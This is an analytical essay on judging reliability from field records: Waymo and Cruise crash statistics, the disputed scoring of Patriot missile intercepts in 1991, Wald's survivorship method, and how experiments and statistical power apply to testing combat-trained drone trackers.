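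Waymo's cars may also drive on easier roads. Quartz (2026) reported the objection that they stick to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Excluding freeways from the benchmark and weighting it by area corrects for much of this, but not for time of day or the choice of street within an area. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Slower streets could explain some of the reduction in serious injuries. But 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent for human drivers. Without mileage for each condition, neither difference shows whether Waymo's driving was easier overall.

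Empty cars also bias the injury comparison in Waymo's favor, since a taxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. But airbags in other vehicles still deploy when a collision is hard enough, and Waymo's airbag figure shows the same 82 percent reduction.

The total also pools every version of the software since 2020. Waymo argues that most of its miles are recent, and more than a third of them come from the first half of 2026. This makes the total a reasonable guide to recent versions on average, but a bad update could easily go unnoticed in it. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes for 22 million miles before anyone fixed it, it would add about 15 crashes, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82 to 81 percent.

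Finally, Waymo's cars can ask a person at a remote center for information when a situation confuses them. Waymo says this has always been part of its design and that an outside audit found its program in line with industry practice. A passenger can fairly judge the whole service, including its staff. But the record does not show how the cars would perform without that help, which would matter a great deal for the hypothetical tracker, because its job begins when the radio link fails.

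### Failures that appeared in service

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled toward the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after some collisions, which is usually helpful but in this case probably made her injuries worse.

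In October 2023, a Cruise driverless car hit a pedestrian, stopped, then moved again and dragged her. Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise then halted driverless service everywhere. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports, and in a separate agreement with federal prosecutors it admitted to submitting a false one. A table of crashes by severity would probably have listed this one as a serious injury even if the car had stayed stopped, so readers would have needed a full description of the crash to learn the most important fact about the software.

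Waymo's failures to stop for school buses never appeared in the crash tables. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around one. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that the school district in Austin had documented 19 more cases. In one, the car passed while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road.

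Waymo's software had special rules for school buses and was designed to avoid blocking them and other priority vehicles. According to recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), a car that had stopped for a bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. As with Cruise, a rule meant to keep traffic moving made the car move when it should have stayed where it was. Waymo has not said publicly which school-bus situations it simulated before releasing this software.

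The recall covered software versions in use from August 20, 2025, until a new release on November 5. At about 2 million miles a week, the fleet would have driven some 22 million miles in that time. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the fault, so its crash comparison could show excellent results for those miles on every measure. The evidence of the fault came from people outside the company who had seen the cars pass the buses.

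Waymo said that by November 17 it had updated its cars and that they now handled school buses better than human drivers. Austin school officials had reported at least five violations after an update meant to fix the problem, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The district had also asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. On December 1 the district issued its 20th citation of the school year and released video of the earlier cases, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). Waymo announced the recall on December 5.

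The fix may not have worked. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review covering 2,895 cars because most known incidents happened after the date Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had improved the software significantly and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

Austin had been recording about 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, two weeks without a violation would happen by chance about 5 percent of the time, so a few school weeks without one would be decent evidence of improvement. Several months without one would be strong evidence, provided that Waymo cars still met stopped school buses as often and the district was still watching for violations. But nobody has published how often the cars meet stopped school buses, so a failure rate per encounter can't be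 calculated from the citations.

Other faults have come to light on the road. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. The company restricted its cars in bad weather the same day and later recalled 3,791 of them, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Driverless cars can also do serious harm without a collision, for example by blocking an ambulance. In July NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police, firefighters and ambulances, as Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes.

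### Simulation before release, records afterwards

Before releasing a new version of its software, Waymo checks it against acceptance criteria, using simulation and other methods, and sets out the reasons for releasing it in an assurance case. The crash comparison comes after release and tests whether this process produces safe cars.

Waymo has combined real and simulated evidence for years. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators at the wheel. When an operator took over to avoid trouble, engineers simulated what the car would have done without the intervention and counted any simulated collision along with the real ones. Otherwise, a careful operator's interventions would have hidden the software's mistakes. Part of the record therefore depends on how accurately the simulator predicts the behavior of the car and everyone around it.

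Simulation can also provide evidence about deaths before the road record can. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but it cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause, because human drivers caused every crash in the set. For example, a human who had just hit someone might drive off, but would be less likely than a driverless car to pull over with that person under the car.

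Field data can reveal those new failures, and engineers can add them to the simulator before the next release. They would still need to watch how the cars behave around real school buses afterwards, since the first correction may not have been enough.

### Why outsiders could check the cars

These calculations were possible because crash reports, mileage and a human benchmark were public. Since 2021, NHTSA has required reports of crashes in which the automation was on at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. Under the current rules, operators must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to a hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. They report less severe crashes monthly, and a property-damage minimum now excludes many trivial ones. The Cruise case shows that a company can break these rules and that it can be penalized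 for doing so.

No national rule requires companies to publish mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, but the other operators mostly do not. For example, outsiders know that Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes serious enough for IIHS to count, but not the cars' full mileage over the same period. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that files reports, but without mileage it can compare only the types of crash, not how often they happen. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that the present system is not good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets grow. Teoh and colleagues want operators to report monthly mileage for each location, and crash reports to show whether the car, a person inside or a remote operator was driving.

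The human benchmark took the longest to build. It comes from crash and traffic records that American police and highway agencies have kept for decades for other purposes, so researchers can compare a new fleet with billions of miles of ordinary driving.

Armed forces could fairly easily supply the number of drones launched, because a unit normally knows it, even if it keeps the number secret. Failure reports and a comparison with human pilots are largely missing on a battlefield. Developers of combat software have no public duty to report each failure comparable to that of driverless-car developers, and a drone crash behind enemy lines produces no police report or complaint from another driver. There is also no public record of pilots flying the same missions by hand, under the same jamming, that could show how many of those drones would have been lost anyway.

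## What combat records can and cannot show

Outsiders have closely examined at least one combat record, that of the American Patriot air-defense system in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and crews tried to shoot them down with Patriot, which engineers had adapted to stop missiles. A computer on the ground tracked each Scud and guided the interceptors toward it. Nobody had used a defense against ballistic missiles in combat before.

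On February 15, 1991, President George H. W. Bush declared at the Raytheon plant that made the Patriot missile, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!" (*New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, Christian Science Monitor, 1992). That would be a success rate of 98 percent. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher et al., 1999) reports that the Army claimed 96 percent in March 1991, 69 percent in May and 59 percent in April 1992. The war was already over, so the figure fell because the same engagements were rescored.

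### How the Army scored Patriot

Patriot crews fired at least one interceptor at each of about 44 Scuds. Their equipment mostly ran without data recorders, apparently because of concern that recorders might cause malfunctions. Operators could print some of the data by pressing a button, but they seldom did. Analysts therefore had to reconstruct what had happened, largely from operators' reports and damage on the ground.

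Patriot operators' screens gave misleading reports of kills. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992) explains that the system signaled a "probable kill" when an interceptor exploded near the point where the computer expected the target to be. The signal could appear even when the interceptor exploded at up to six times the distance needed for a likely kill. Fragments spread over an area that grows with the square of the distance, so a Scud six times as far away would be hit by about one thirty-sixth as many. On Patriot's first day of operation in Israel, crews reported hits on Scuds that flew on and exploded on the ground.

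*Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), testimony on behalf of GAO, described how the Army arrived at a success rate of about 70 percent. One of the Army's two main sources was a spreadsheet that an Army manager had compiled from telephone calls, only to keep up with events. In several cases, operators reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles launched, perhaps because two crews claimed the same Scud.

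The other source was a draft study of ground damage. It counted a warhead as destroyed unless someone had found damage from it, but some units never looked for any. The study covered only about a third of the Saudi engagements and relied on one engineer, who always reached the sites days or weeks after impact, when people had often filled in the craters.

Counting an engagement as a success whenever no damage is found can produce almost any success rate. Suppose Patriot had stopped none of the roughly 28 Scuds it engaged over Saudi Arabia, and investigators had found damage from eight of them. The other 20 would count as successes, for a rate of 71 percent. The Army's final figure for Saudi Arabia was 70 percent, although by then the Army was also using other evidence.

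An unexploded warhead was also ambiguous evidence of a successful interception, because it might have failed to explode anyway. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged broke up in flight or failed to explode, and one of these duds landed in Israel before Patriot arrived there.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reported strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud, for only 4 of the 44 engagements, or about 9 percent. Another 16 percent had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that an interceptor came close. The Army claimed success in 26 engagements, or 59 percent, but 22 of those lacked strong evidence.

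The claim also depended on the definition of success. Four of the 26 claimed successes were Scuds that Patriot had supposedly pushed off course or made explode weakly. Counting only destroyed warheads would reduce the success rate to 50 percent.

### What the television cameras recorded

News crews filmed many of the engagements. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) used this footage to score Patriot independently. The cameras took 30 frames a second, and a Scud traveled roughly 33 to 70 meters between frames, depending on its altitude. Since an interceptor had to explode within about 5 to 10 meters of the Scud to be effective, the footage could reveal a large miss but could not confirm a hit.

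Lewis and Postol measured the gap between the Scud and the explosion, using the distance the Scud moved between frames as their unit. The explosion happened at an unknown moment between two frames, so the measured gap could be wrong by up to one unit. They called an attempt a clear miss only if the measured gap was at least three units, which meant the Scud was more than 60 meters from the explosion even after subtracting the largest possible error.

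An analysis of camera footage of Patriot engagements scored up to 29 of them, counted 28 as failures and found no destroyed warhead. The Army's figure allows only 18 failures in all 44 engagements. The two counts cannot both be right, even if Patriot stopped every Scud that the cameras missed.

GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reports that experts from industry, universities and the Army said the footage was too poor to show hits or misses. One camera cannot show depth, and broadcasters may have spliced clips from different engagements. GAO did not do its own technical review of the videos. Sullivan's group, a panel of physicists, later examined the method in detail and rejected most of the criticism of it, although one member doubted whether Lewis and Postol had correctly identified the warhead.

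In *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999) argued that the scoring rules made it almost impossible for an engagement to count as a success. Stein and Kantelis worked for Raytheon. The three sorted the 29 engagements by what they considered the best evidence of failure in each.

| Best evidence that Patriot failed | Engagements |
|---|---|
| Extensive damage on the ground | 8 |
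| Every interceptor clearly missed | 4 |
| The Scud's light came out of the explosion unchanged | 3 |
| A flash on the ground | 12 |
| Other reasons | 2 |

Stein and colleagues accepted only the eight failures with extensive damage. Adding the clear misses brings the count to 12, which still fits the Army's total of 18. The contradiction therefore depends heavily on the flashes. The physicists thought the flashes were consistent with exploding warheads. Stein's group replied that a heavy object could flash just from hitting the ground at high speed.

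By the physicists' figures, a whole Scud hit the ground with more than twice the energy of its explosive charge, but a detached warhead hit with only about 7 percent as much. Since the Scuds typically broke up in the air, impact alone is a less convincing explanation for most of the flashes. Stein and colleagues cite tests in which much smaller objects also flashed brightly, however, so it remains possible.

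Even if Raytheon's engineers were right about every flash, they would only have removed evidence that Patriot failed. The Army's claim would still require evidence that Patriot destroyed the warheads. Israeli military officers credited it with destroying one and perhaps partially damaging two more.

The two sides agreed almost completely on the lessons. They thought a weapon's program office and manufacturer should not be the only ones to judge it after a war, as happened with Patriot. The Army paid Raytheon, the manufacturer, $520,000 to help with that analysis. Sullivan and colleagues also suggested assigning technical staff to combat units to collect data, because operators have no time to do it.

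GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that the military and manufacturers had also made many overstated, misleading or unverifiable claims about weapons besides Patriot in the same war, including the F-117 aircraft and the Tomahawk missile.

### Learning from aircraft that did not return

A drone can easily carry the recorder that Patriot lacked, but the recording may be lost with the drone. Abraham Wald studied a similar problem during World War II at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) describes the group's history. In the popular story, officers want to put armor where returning bombers have the most bullet holes, and Wald tells them to put it where the bombers have none. American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* notes that websites have embellished the story with pictures of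 the wrong aircraft and sketches supposedly by Wald.

The mathematics is more useful than the story. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of his wartime memoranda, showed how to estimate a plane's vulnerability from the damage to those that return. Suppose 1,000 bombers take off and 924 come back, of which 700 have no hits, 160 have one and 64 have two. Assume that only enemy hits bring bombers down and that each hit leaves the same chance of survival, q. Dividing the survivors with one hit by q gives the number that enemy fire would have hit once, and dividing those with two hits by q² does the same for two. Together, these must equal the 300 bombers that did not return unhit:

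160/q + 64/q² = 300

The solution is q = 0.8, so a hit has a one in five chance of bringing down a bomber. The equation also implies that 200 bombers took exactly one hit and that 160 of them returned. If the engines make up a fifth of the target area and hits land evenly, about 40 of the 200 hits struck engines. If only 10 of the 160 survivors have a hole in an engine, the chance of surviving an engine hit is 10 in 40, compared with 150 in 160 for a hit anywhere else. Someone who looked only at these survivors would see that just 6 percent of the holes were in engines and might leave the engines without armor.

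Analysts later used Wald's method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars. It works only because the air force knows how many planes took off and can make a reasonable assumption about why some did not return. The same conditions apply to drones. In the earlier example of 1,000 jammed missions, 600 memory cards came back, and 570 of them showed a success. The tracker's true success rate could be anywhere from 57 percent, if it failed on all 400 missing missions, to 97 percent, if it succeeded on all of them.

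Suppose the same unit also loses 300 drones in every 1,000 comparable flights without jamming. If jammed flights face the same dangers apart from the jamming, about 300 of the 400 missing drones would have gone down anyway. That leaves 700 flights on which the tracker determined the result, with 570 successes, 30 recorded failures and 100 drones that presumably went down because the tracker failed. The estimated success rate is 570 in 700, or 81 percent.

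This is much better than a range of 40 points, but it depends on the comparison. Places protected by jammers often have other defenses too. If those defenses would have brought down 350 of the drones anyway, the estimate rises to 88 percent, and no number of extra memory cards would show which figure is right.

### Failures without a clear cause

Observers often cannot tell why a drone failed, even when they see it happen. Combat footage that appeared in January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 drone locking on to an armored vehicle, then turning away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) treats this as one of several reported faults in the drone's automatic lock. The footage does not show what the software was responding to when the drone turned away.

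Developers give several explanations for failures of machine vision, the software that lets a drone memorize a target's image and follow it. The head of one Ukrainian manufacturer blamed weak guidance algorithms and said Russian jammers along the front made it hard to stay connected to a drone after launch. Another manufacturer said its drones had trouble following moving targets and that small drones' cameras could not recognize targets 500 meters away. A pilot's mistake or a gust of wind could leave much the same wreckage as any of these failures.

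The cause a developer assigns to lost flights can greatly change a reliability figure. Suppose a tracker succeeds on 60 flights in 100, fails on 10 because of a confirmed software fault, and disappears on 30 after the radio signal drops. A developer who blames the jammer for those 30 and excludes them can report 60 successes in 70, or 86 percent. But the tracker is meant to keep working after the signal drops, so a buyer most needs to know about the flights that were excluded.

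### Attempts that nobody counted

A unit may record the target it destroyed and leave out the drones it used up. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation can often reduce the number of drones needed to achieve an objective from eight or nine to one or two. If a unit destroys ten targets with 85 drones, a list of targets shows ten successes, even though only 12 percent of the drones succeeded.

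The Army's Patriot assessment had the same gap. It omitted the number of interceptors the crews had fired, and its detailed analysis covered only about 86 percent of them. The deputy project manager told GAO that the number was irrelevant to Patriot's effectiveness. But the number matters because crews can run out of interceptors, and they had fired at least 45 percent of theirs at debris or false targets.

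Failed attempts also go missing from the record when people save mainly the videos that show success. Soldiers can use a recording of a hit to prove to commanders that the target is gone and to show other crews what worked. A recording of static is useful mainly to engineers trying to fix the software.

Ukraine also awards its units points for hits that they can confirm on video. This should improve the record of hits, because a unit has to show what it struck, but misses earn nothing, so units have less reason to upload them. If a unit hits its target on 40 of 100 missions and uploads 38 of the hits and 6 of the misses, the archive will show a success rate of 86 percent instead of 40. Points can also influence which targets crews choose, so the videos may be a poor guide to what drones usually encounter.

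### Labels and data quality

Ukraine flies more than 9,000 drones a day, which collect terabytes of video. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* draws on interviews with more than a dozen AI developers, drone makers and military insiders, who consistently said that the quality of battlefield data varies widely. The data are also often scattered among units and databases.

A developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" said the hard part is getting enough data that people have properly cleaned and labeled, which takes more time and money than anything except training the model. In his experience, good data and labels matter far more than a good model. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works in Ukraine, put more weight on quantity and said his company had trained its AI on millions of videos. Both could be right about training, because a model can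 learn from a large collection even if some of its labels are wrong.

Wrong labels distort a reliability estimate more. Suppose a tracker fails on 5 percent of flights, and video reviewers mislabel 5 percent of the successes and 5 percent of the failures. They will record a failure rate of 9.5 percent, nearly double the true rate, because there are more successes to mislabel. For a tracker that fails once in 1,000 flights, they would record about 5 percent, and almost every recorded failure would be a mistake. If reviewers instead count doubtful cases as successes, as the Army did with missing damage, the recorded failure rate will be too low.

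Counting frames can make a collection seem larger than it is. When Ukraine opened its data to foreign partners, Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov described millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. If that means 3 million frames from 30,000 flights, each flight supplied an average of 100 frames, or about three seconds of video at 30 frames a second. The frames from one flight probably show the same vehicle in the same light, so the relevant number for judging reliability is the 30,000 flights.

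Even a large, clean collection may not suit the task. Another National Guard developer, "Jack," noted that detecting a large attack drone at long range is a different problem from tracking a small quadcopter at 200 meters, and that night thermal video needs its own training and evaluation. An archive of millions of frames may contain very little that is useful for testing how well a tracker follows trucks at dusk.

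### Hit rates with and without machine guidance

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Its paper draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of which sell this technology.

A large improvement is plausible, because a pilot who loses the radio link near the target usually loses the drone too, and software that can finish the flight removes this common cause of failure. But CSIS's summary also describes strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits only the upper end of the starting range, 20 percent. Going from 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent multiplies the success rate by three and a half to four, while going from 10 to 70 percent multiplies it by seven.

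The summary does not give the number of flights behind these rates or show that the two groups flew under similar conditions. Drones with guidance were scarce, so units may have saved them for their best crews or most visible targets. They may also have used them where jamming was worst, so the comparison would understate the benefit. The two rates may also be based on different definitions of a hit, because CSIS says Ukrainian forces expect autonomous drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" instead of at a specific point.

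Manual drones' low success rate could also be due more to bad conditions than to poor flying. Suppose they hit their targets 60 percent of the time with a clear signal and 5 percent under jamming. A unit with a clear signal on 18 percent of its flights would have an overall success rate of about 15 percent. On a quieter part of the front, with a clear signal on 90 percent of flights, the same pilots and drones would succeed about 55 percent of the time. Conditions probably do not explain most of the reported difference, but without knowing them, nobody can tell how much of it the software caused.

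Other accounts from the same period are less optimistic. CSIS reports that target recognition works at an average of 1 kilometer in combat, but the Institute for the Study of War cites a manufacturer who described failures at 500 meters. He had been testing machine vision for almost two years, and in May 2025 he called the technology "raw." He said that it normally worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances, but had more trouble on the quadcopters that soldiers use near the front. An average over both types would not accurately describe either one.

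Machine guidance was also rare. In 2024, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year. CSIS found that the battlefield did not yet have autonomy as the US military defines it, which requires a system to pursue its goals in unpredictable surroundings with little or no supervision. A Ukrainian attack near Kharkiv in December 2024 used only uncrewed vehicles, but people steered them remotely.

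In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. It described Russian trials with groups of two to six drones that reportedly chose targets without an operator's approval, but it could not establish how well such systems worked. CSIS likewise described swarming as small-scale experimentation, although Swarmer already counted tens of thousands of missions.

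Use has probably grown since then. But in March 2026, Euromaidan Press still described the weapons in Ukraine's new data program as semi-autonomous, and according to Swarmer's own account that spring, operators marked the targets. Combat records from this war therefore mostly document people and software working together.

### Faults that only combat revealed

Despite their defects, combat records are very good at exposing false assumptions. The Army had prepared Patriot for Soviet missiles, but Iraq had lengthened its Scuds and reduced their warheads to increase their range. The modified Scuds flew faster than the Soviet version and tended to break up on the way down, surrounding the warhead with debris. The debris accidentally worked like decoys, and Patriot often fired at the wrong piece. A simulator designer working from the Soviet missile's specifications would have had little reason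 to include this breakup.

A software fault in Patriot was even harder to anticipate. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the system's tracking calculation became less accurate the longer its computer ran. At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, one battery had been running for more than 100 hours when the error made it look in the wrong place for an incoming Scud, which it failed to intercept. Testers could simulate 30,000 engagements without seeing this fault if they restarted the computer before each one.

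By the rule of three, 30,000 simulated flights without a failure would support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If a real drone then fails within its first 10 flights, that is strong evidence against the claim, because a system that reliable would fail so early only about one time in 1,000. A failure within the first 5,000 flights would be unsurprising, since at least one would occur 39 percent of the time even at the claimed rate. A single failure can therefore refute a claimed rate only if it comes early enough, but it can refute a claim that failures never happen whenever it comes.

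Combat data can also reveal a fault when the record is incomplete. Missing flight records make it impossible to calculate how often Patriot's clock problem occurred, but engineers needed only one well-understood case to know that it existed. Israeli data had already indicated some loss of accuracy two weeks before Dhahran, so even a small amount of data can be valuable if someone reads it in time.

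Combat in Ukraine has also corrected developers' expectations. Both sides had hoped machine vision would overcome jamming, but after the problems of 2024 and early 2025 they began scaling up drones that trail a long optical fiber. The fiber carries the pilot's commands, so a radio jammer cannot interrupt them. The technology is old, and engineers could use it without waiting for the software to improve.

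### How quickly the record ages

The same change shows why old combat data lose value. By mid-2023, Russia and Ukraine were working on machine vision to get around jamming. Russia introduced it on the Lancet-3 later that year, and Ukraine demonstrated its own version in March 2024. From the middle of 2024, Russia's fiber-optic drones were causing new problems for Ukrainian forces, and by May 2025 Ukraine was racing to catch up in production. A jamming log from early 2024 might still help someone designing a radio-controlled drone, but it would be of very little use for a fiber-optic one.

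Adaptation can be even faster. In August 1990, the Army and its contractor changed Patriot's software in less than a week so that it could engage the faster Iraqi Scuds. They made two more changes after the fighting began in January 1991, one to intercept Scuds at higher altitudes and the other to reduce false targets. The war was over by the end of February, so even this short combat record covers several versions of the system.

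Images of targets also become outdated. CSIS reports that target-recognition models need continual new data from the battlefield because enemies keep improving their camouflage and decoys. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defense companies, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine's advantage comes from constantly updating its data. This argument is more persuasive than one based on the size of the archive, because a large collection of images of uncovered trucks may not help much once every crew covers its truck with nets.

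Suppose a company collects data from 5,000 missions a month, and the data lose half their value every six months. Its collection will never be worth more than fresh data from about 43,000 missions, because the old data eventually lose value as fast as new data add it. If the company stops collecting, a quarter of the value will remain after a year.

A competitor that starts with no data and collects at the same rate would reach half of that maximum in six months and three-quarters in a year. The six-month figure is hypothetical, and some data age much more slowly. Unless most data age that slowly, a company's access to the front next month is worth more than its mission count from two years ago.

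## What a claim about combat data would have to show

Developers who advertise their combat data may be claiming that the data train better models, that nothing else would work as well, that the resulting software is reliable, or that the benefit carries over to other wars. Each claim is testable, and a company that flies thousands of missions a month could run most of the tests itself.

### Two trackers that differ only in their data

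To test whether combat data train a better tracker, the developer would train two trackers with the same network, training time and number of examples. One would learn partly from combat recordings, and the other only from range flights and synthetic images. The developer should repeat the training several times for each, because otherwise one lucky run could decide the result.

The trackers would then fly new missions, later than any in either training set. This keeps frames from the same afternoon from appearing in both training and test data, where a tracker could score well just by recognizing a particular truck. Testing on a random sample of the recordings would be easier but wouldn't prevent this. Later missions also show whether training on data from last month's jamming still helps.

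Trackers should be assigned to drones at random, because pilots might otherwise save the one they trust for difficult flights. Every launch should then count toward its assigned tracker, even if the pilot takes over or the drone disappears. Medical researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis, and it prevents flights from being excluded because they went badly.

Suppose the tracker without combat data succeeds on 70 percent of missions, and the developer wants to be able to detect a rise to 75 percent. By convention, the developer accepts a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and asks for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80 percent power. The number of missions for each tracker is

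n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.70)² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With 1,250 missions each, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so the developer would have to observe a gap of at least 3.5 points for it to be statistically significant. If the true gap were 5 points, the developer would observe a gap of at least 3.5 points four times in five.

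The experiment takes 2,500 missions, or about two weeks at Swarmer's earlier pace of nearly 5,000 a month. A company with 100,000 missions therefore can't cite a shortage of flights as a reason not to run it, unless very few of them use the function in question. If only 2 percent involve a jammed link, as in the earlier invented example, 2,500 jammed missions would take about two years. The developer could instead look for a larger effect, such as a rise from 70 to 80 percent, which takes only about 290 missions per tracker to detect. If combat data are as valuable as developers say, a large effect should not be hard to find.

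Splitting the results raises the number quickly. The table assumes that missions divide equally among the categories.

| What the developer wants to detect | Missions needed in total |
|---|---|
| A rise from 70 to 75 percent overall | 2,500 |
| The same rise at each of three levels of jamming | 7,500 |
| The same rise at each level, for each of four software versions | 30,000 |
| All 12 of those comparisons, with a 5 percent chance of any false alarm | 52,000 |

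The last row is higher because 12 comparisons, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm 46 percent of the time. Real missions also do not divide equally among conditions. If heavy jamming occurs on 5 percent of missions, testing one version under those conditions takes 50,000 missions in total, and testing four versions takes 200,000. Even a very busy company has to decide in advance which conditions matter most.

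### Randomizing in a war

Many people will dislike choosing a soldier's software by lottery. If the combat-trained tracker is 5 percentage points better, about 60 of the 1,250 missions flown with the other tracker will fail because of the experiment.

Doctors accept that some patients in a trial will get the worse treatment when nobody knows which treatment is better. There is often similar uncertainty about a retrained tracker, which may do worse than the old one in places nobody checked. The objection to withholding the new tracker from some units is also weaker if it needs a computer that is in short supply, because some units would have to go without it anyway and a lottery is a fair way to choose them.

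Randomly assigning trackers is much harder to defend when a mistake could injure someone. It seems acceptable for a drone that only films if both trackers have passed safety tests, commanders can overrule the assignment, and the trial stops early if one tracker does badly. Worse recognition in a weapon could endanger civilians who never agreed to take part, so that comparison should be done on a test range.

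A staggered release is easier to accept because everyone soon gets the new version. Twelve units might receive it in random order, two a week, while those still waiting serve as a comparison group. A new jammer that appears in the third week can then affect both groups. But this design needs more missions, because those flown by the same unit in the same week tend to have similar results. With 100 missions per unit each week and a correlation of 0.05 between them, a simple comparison of units would need about 7,400 missions per tracker instead of 1,250. Comparing each unit with its own earlier results would avoid some of these extra missions.

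### Replaying old flights

Log replay puts nobody at risk. The developer runs both trackers on the same recorded flights. Because both process the same dust and trucks, chance has less influence on the difference between their results. Suppose the combat-trained tracker succeeds where the other fails on 8 percent of recordings, and the reverse happens on 3 percent. About 340 recordings are then enough to detect the 5-point difference with the same power as 2,500 live missions.

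Replaying recorded footage works well for testing recognition alone, because the next frame is the same however the tracker interprets the current one. But the tracker also steers the drone, so a recording stops being a fair test once the new tracker would have steered the drone differently.

If the two trackers have a 99 percent chance of choosing the same movement in any given second, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree for the whole two minutes on only 0.99^120, or about 30 percent, of flights. These will mostly be easy flights, with a bare truck on an open road, so a comparison limited to them would miss most of the difference between the trackers.

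Developers can score each recording up to the first disagreement, but that tests single decisions rather than whole missions. They can also let a simulator take over at that point, but then the result depends on the simulator.

In a third method, which must be set up before the flights, the old tracker sometimes chooses at random between two equally safe movements and records the odds. Analysts can then give more weight to flights on which it happened to do what the new tracker would have done. In principle this gives an unbiased estimate, but so few flights match over 120 consecutive decisions that the estimate is very imprecise.

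None of these methods recovers data from flights whose memory cards never came back. Replay is therefore useful for rejecting a bad tracker before it flies, but it gives a poor estimate of how often a good one will complete its mission.

### How much combat data is enough

To test the claim that no other data would do as well as combat data, a developer has to plot a tracker's success rate against the amount of combat data used to train it. The developer trains the same tracker on increasing amounts of combat data, with and without the best available synthetic data, and scores every version on the same later missions. The success rates below are invented.

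| Combat recordings used in training | Combat data only | With synthetic data added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 62% |
| 500 | 48% | 71% |
| 5,000 | 66% | 74% |
| 50,000 | 75% | 75% |

With these results, the developer could fairly say that some combat data are essential, since synthetic data alone reach only 62 percent. But a rival with 500 combat recordings and a good simulator would come within 4 percentage points of a company with 50,000. A rival with 5,000 would come within 1 point, a difference that would take about 30,000 missions per tracker to detect. The developer's claim would look much stronger if the right-hand column stayed far below 75 percent until the number of combat recordings was very large. Someone other than the developer should make the synthetic data, because the developer benefits if the rival performs badly.

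A similar comparison would test whether the advantage keeps growing as data accumulates. The developer would train one tracker on the whole archive and another on only the last three months of it. If both performed equally well, the older missions would no longer be improving the tracker.

Ukraine could run these experiments fairly easily. Its defense ministry's Avengers Labs platform holds more than 5 million labeled frames from combat. Developers submit their training code and the platform does the training, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. The ministry therefore controls what data each model learns from, and could run one company's code on data from 500 flights, then from 5,000, and compare the results.

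LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026) reports that more than 30 Ukrainian companies already train models on the Avengers Labs platform, and that three of the resulting products are in use at the front. Companies evidently find the platform's combat data useful, but nobody can tell how much it contributes to the products' performance without comparing them with versions trained on less of it.

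### A record that starts before takeoff

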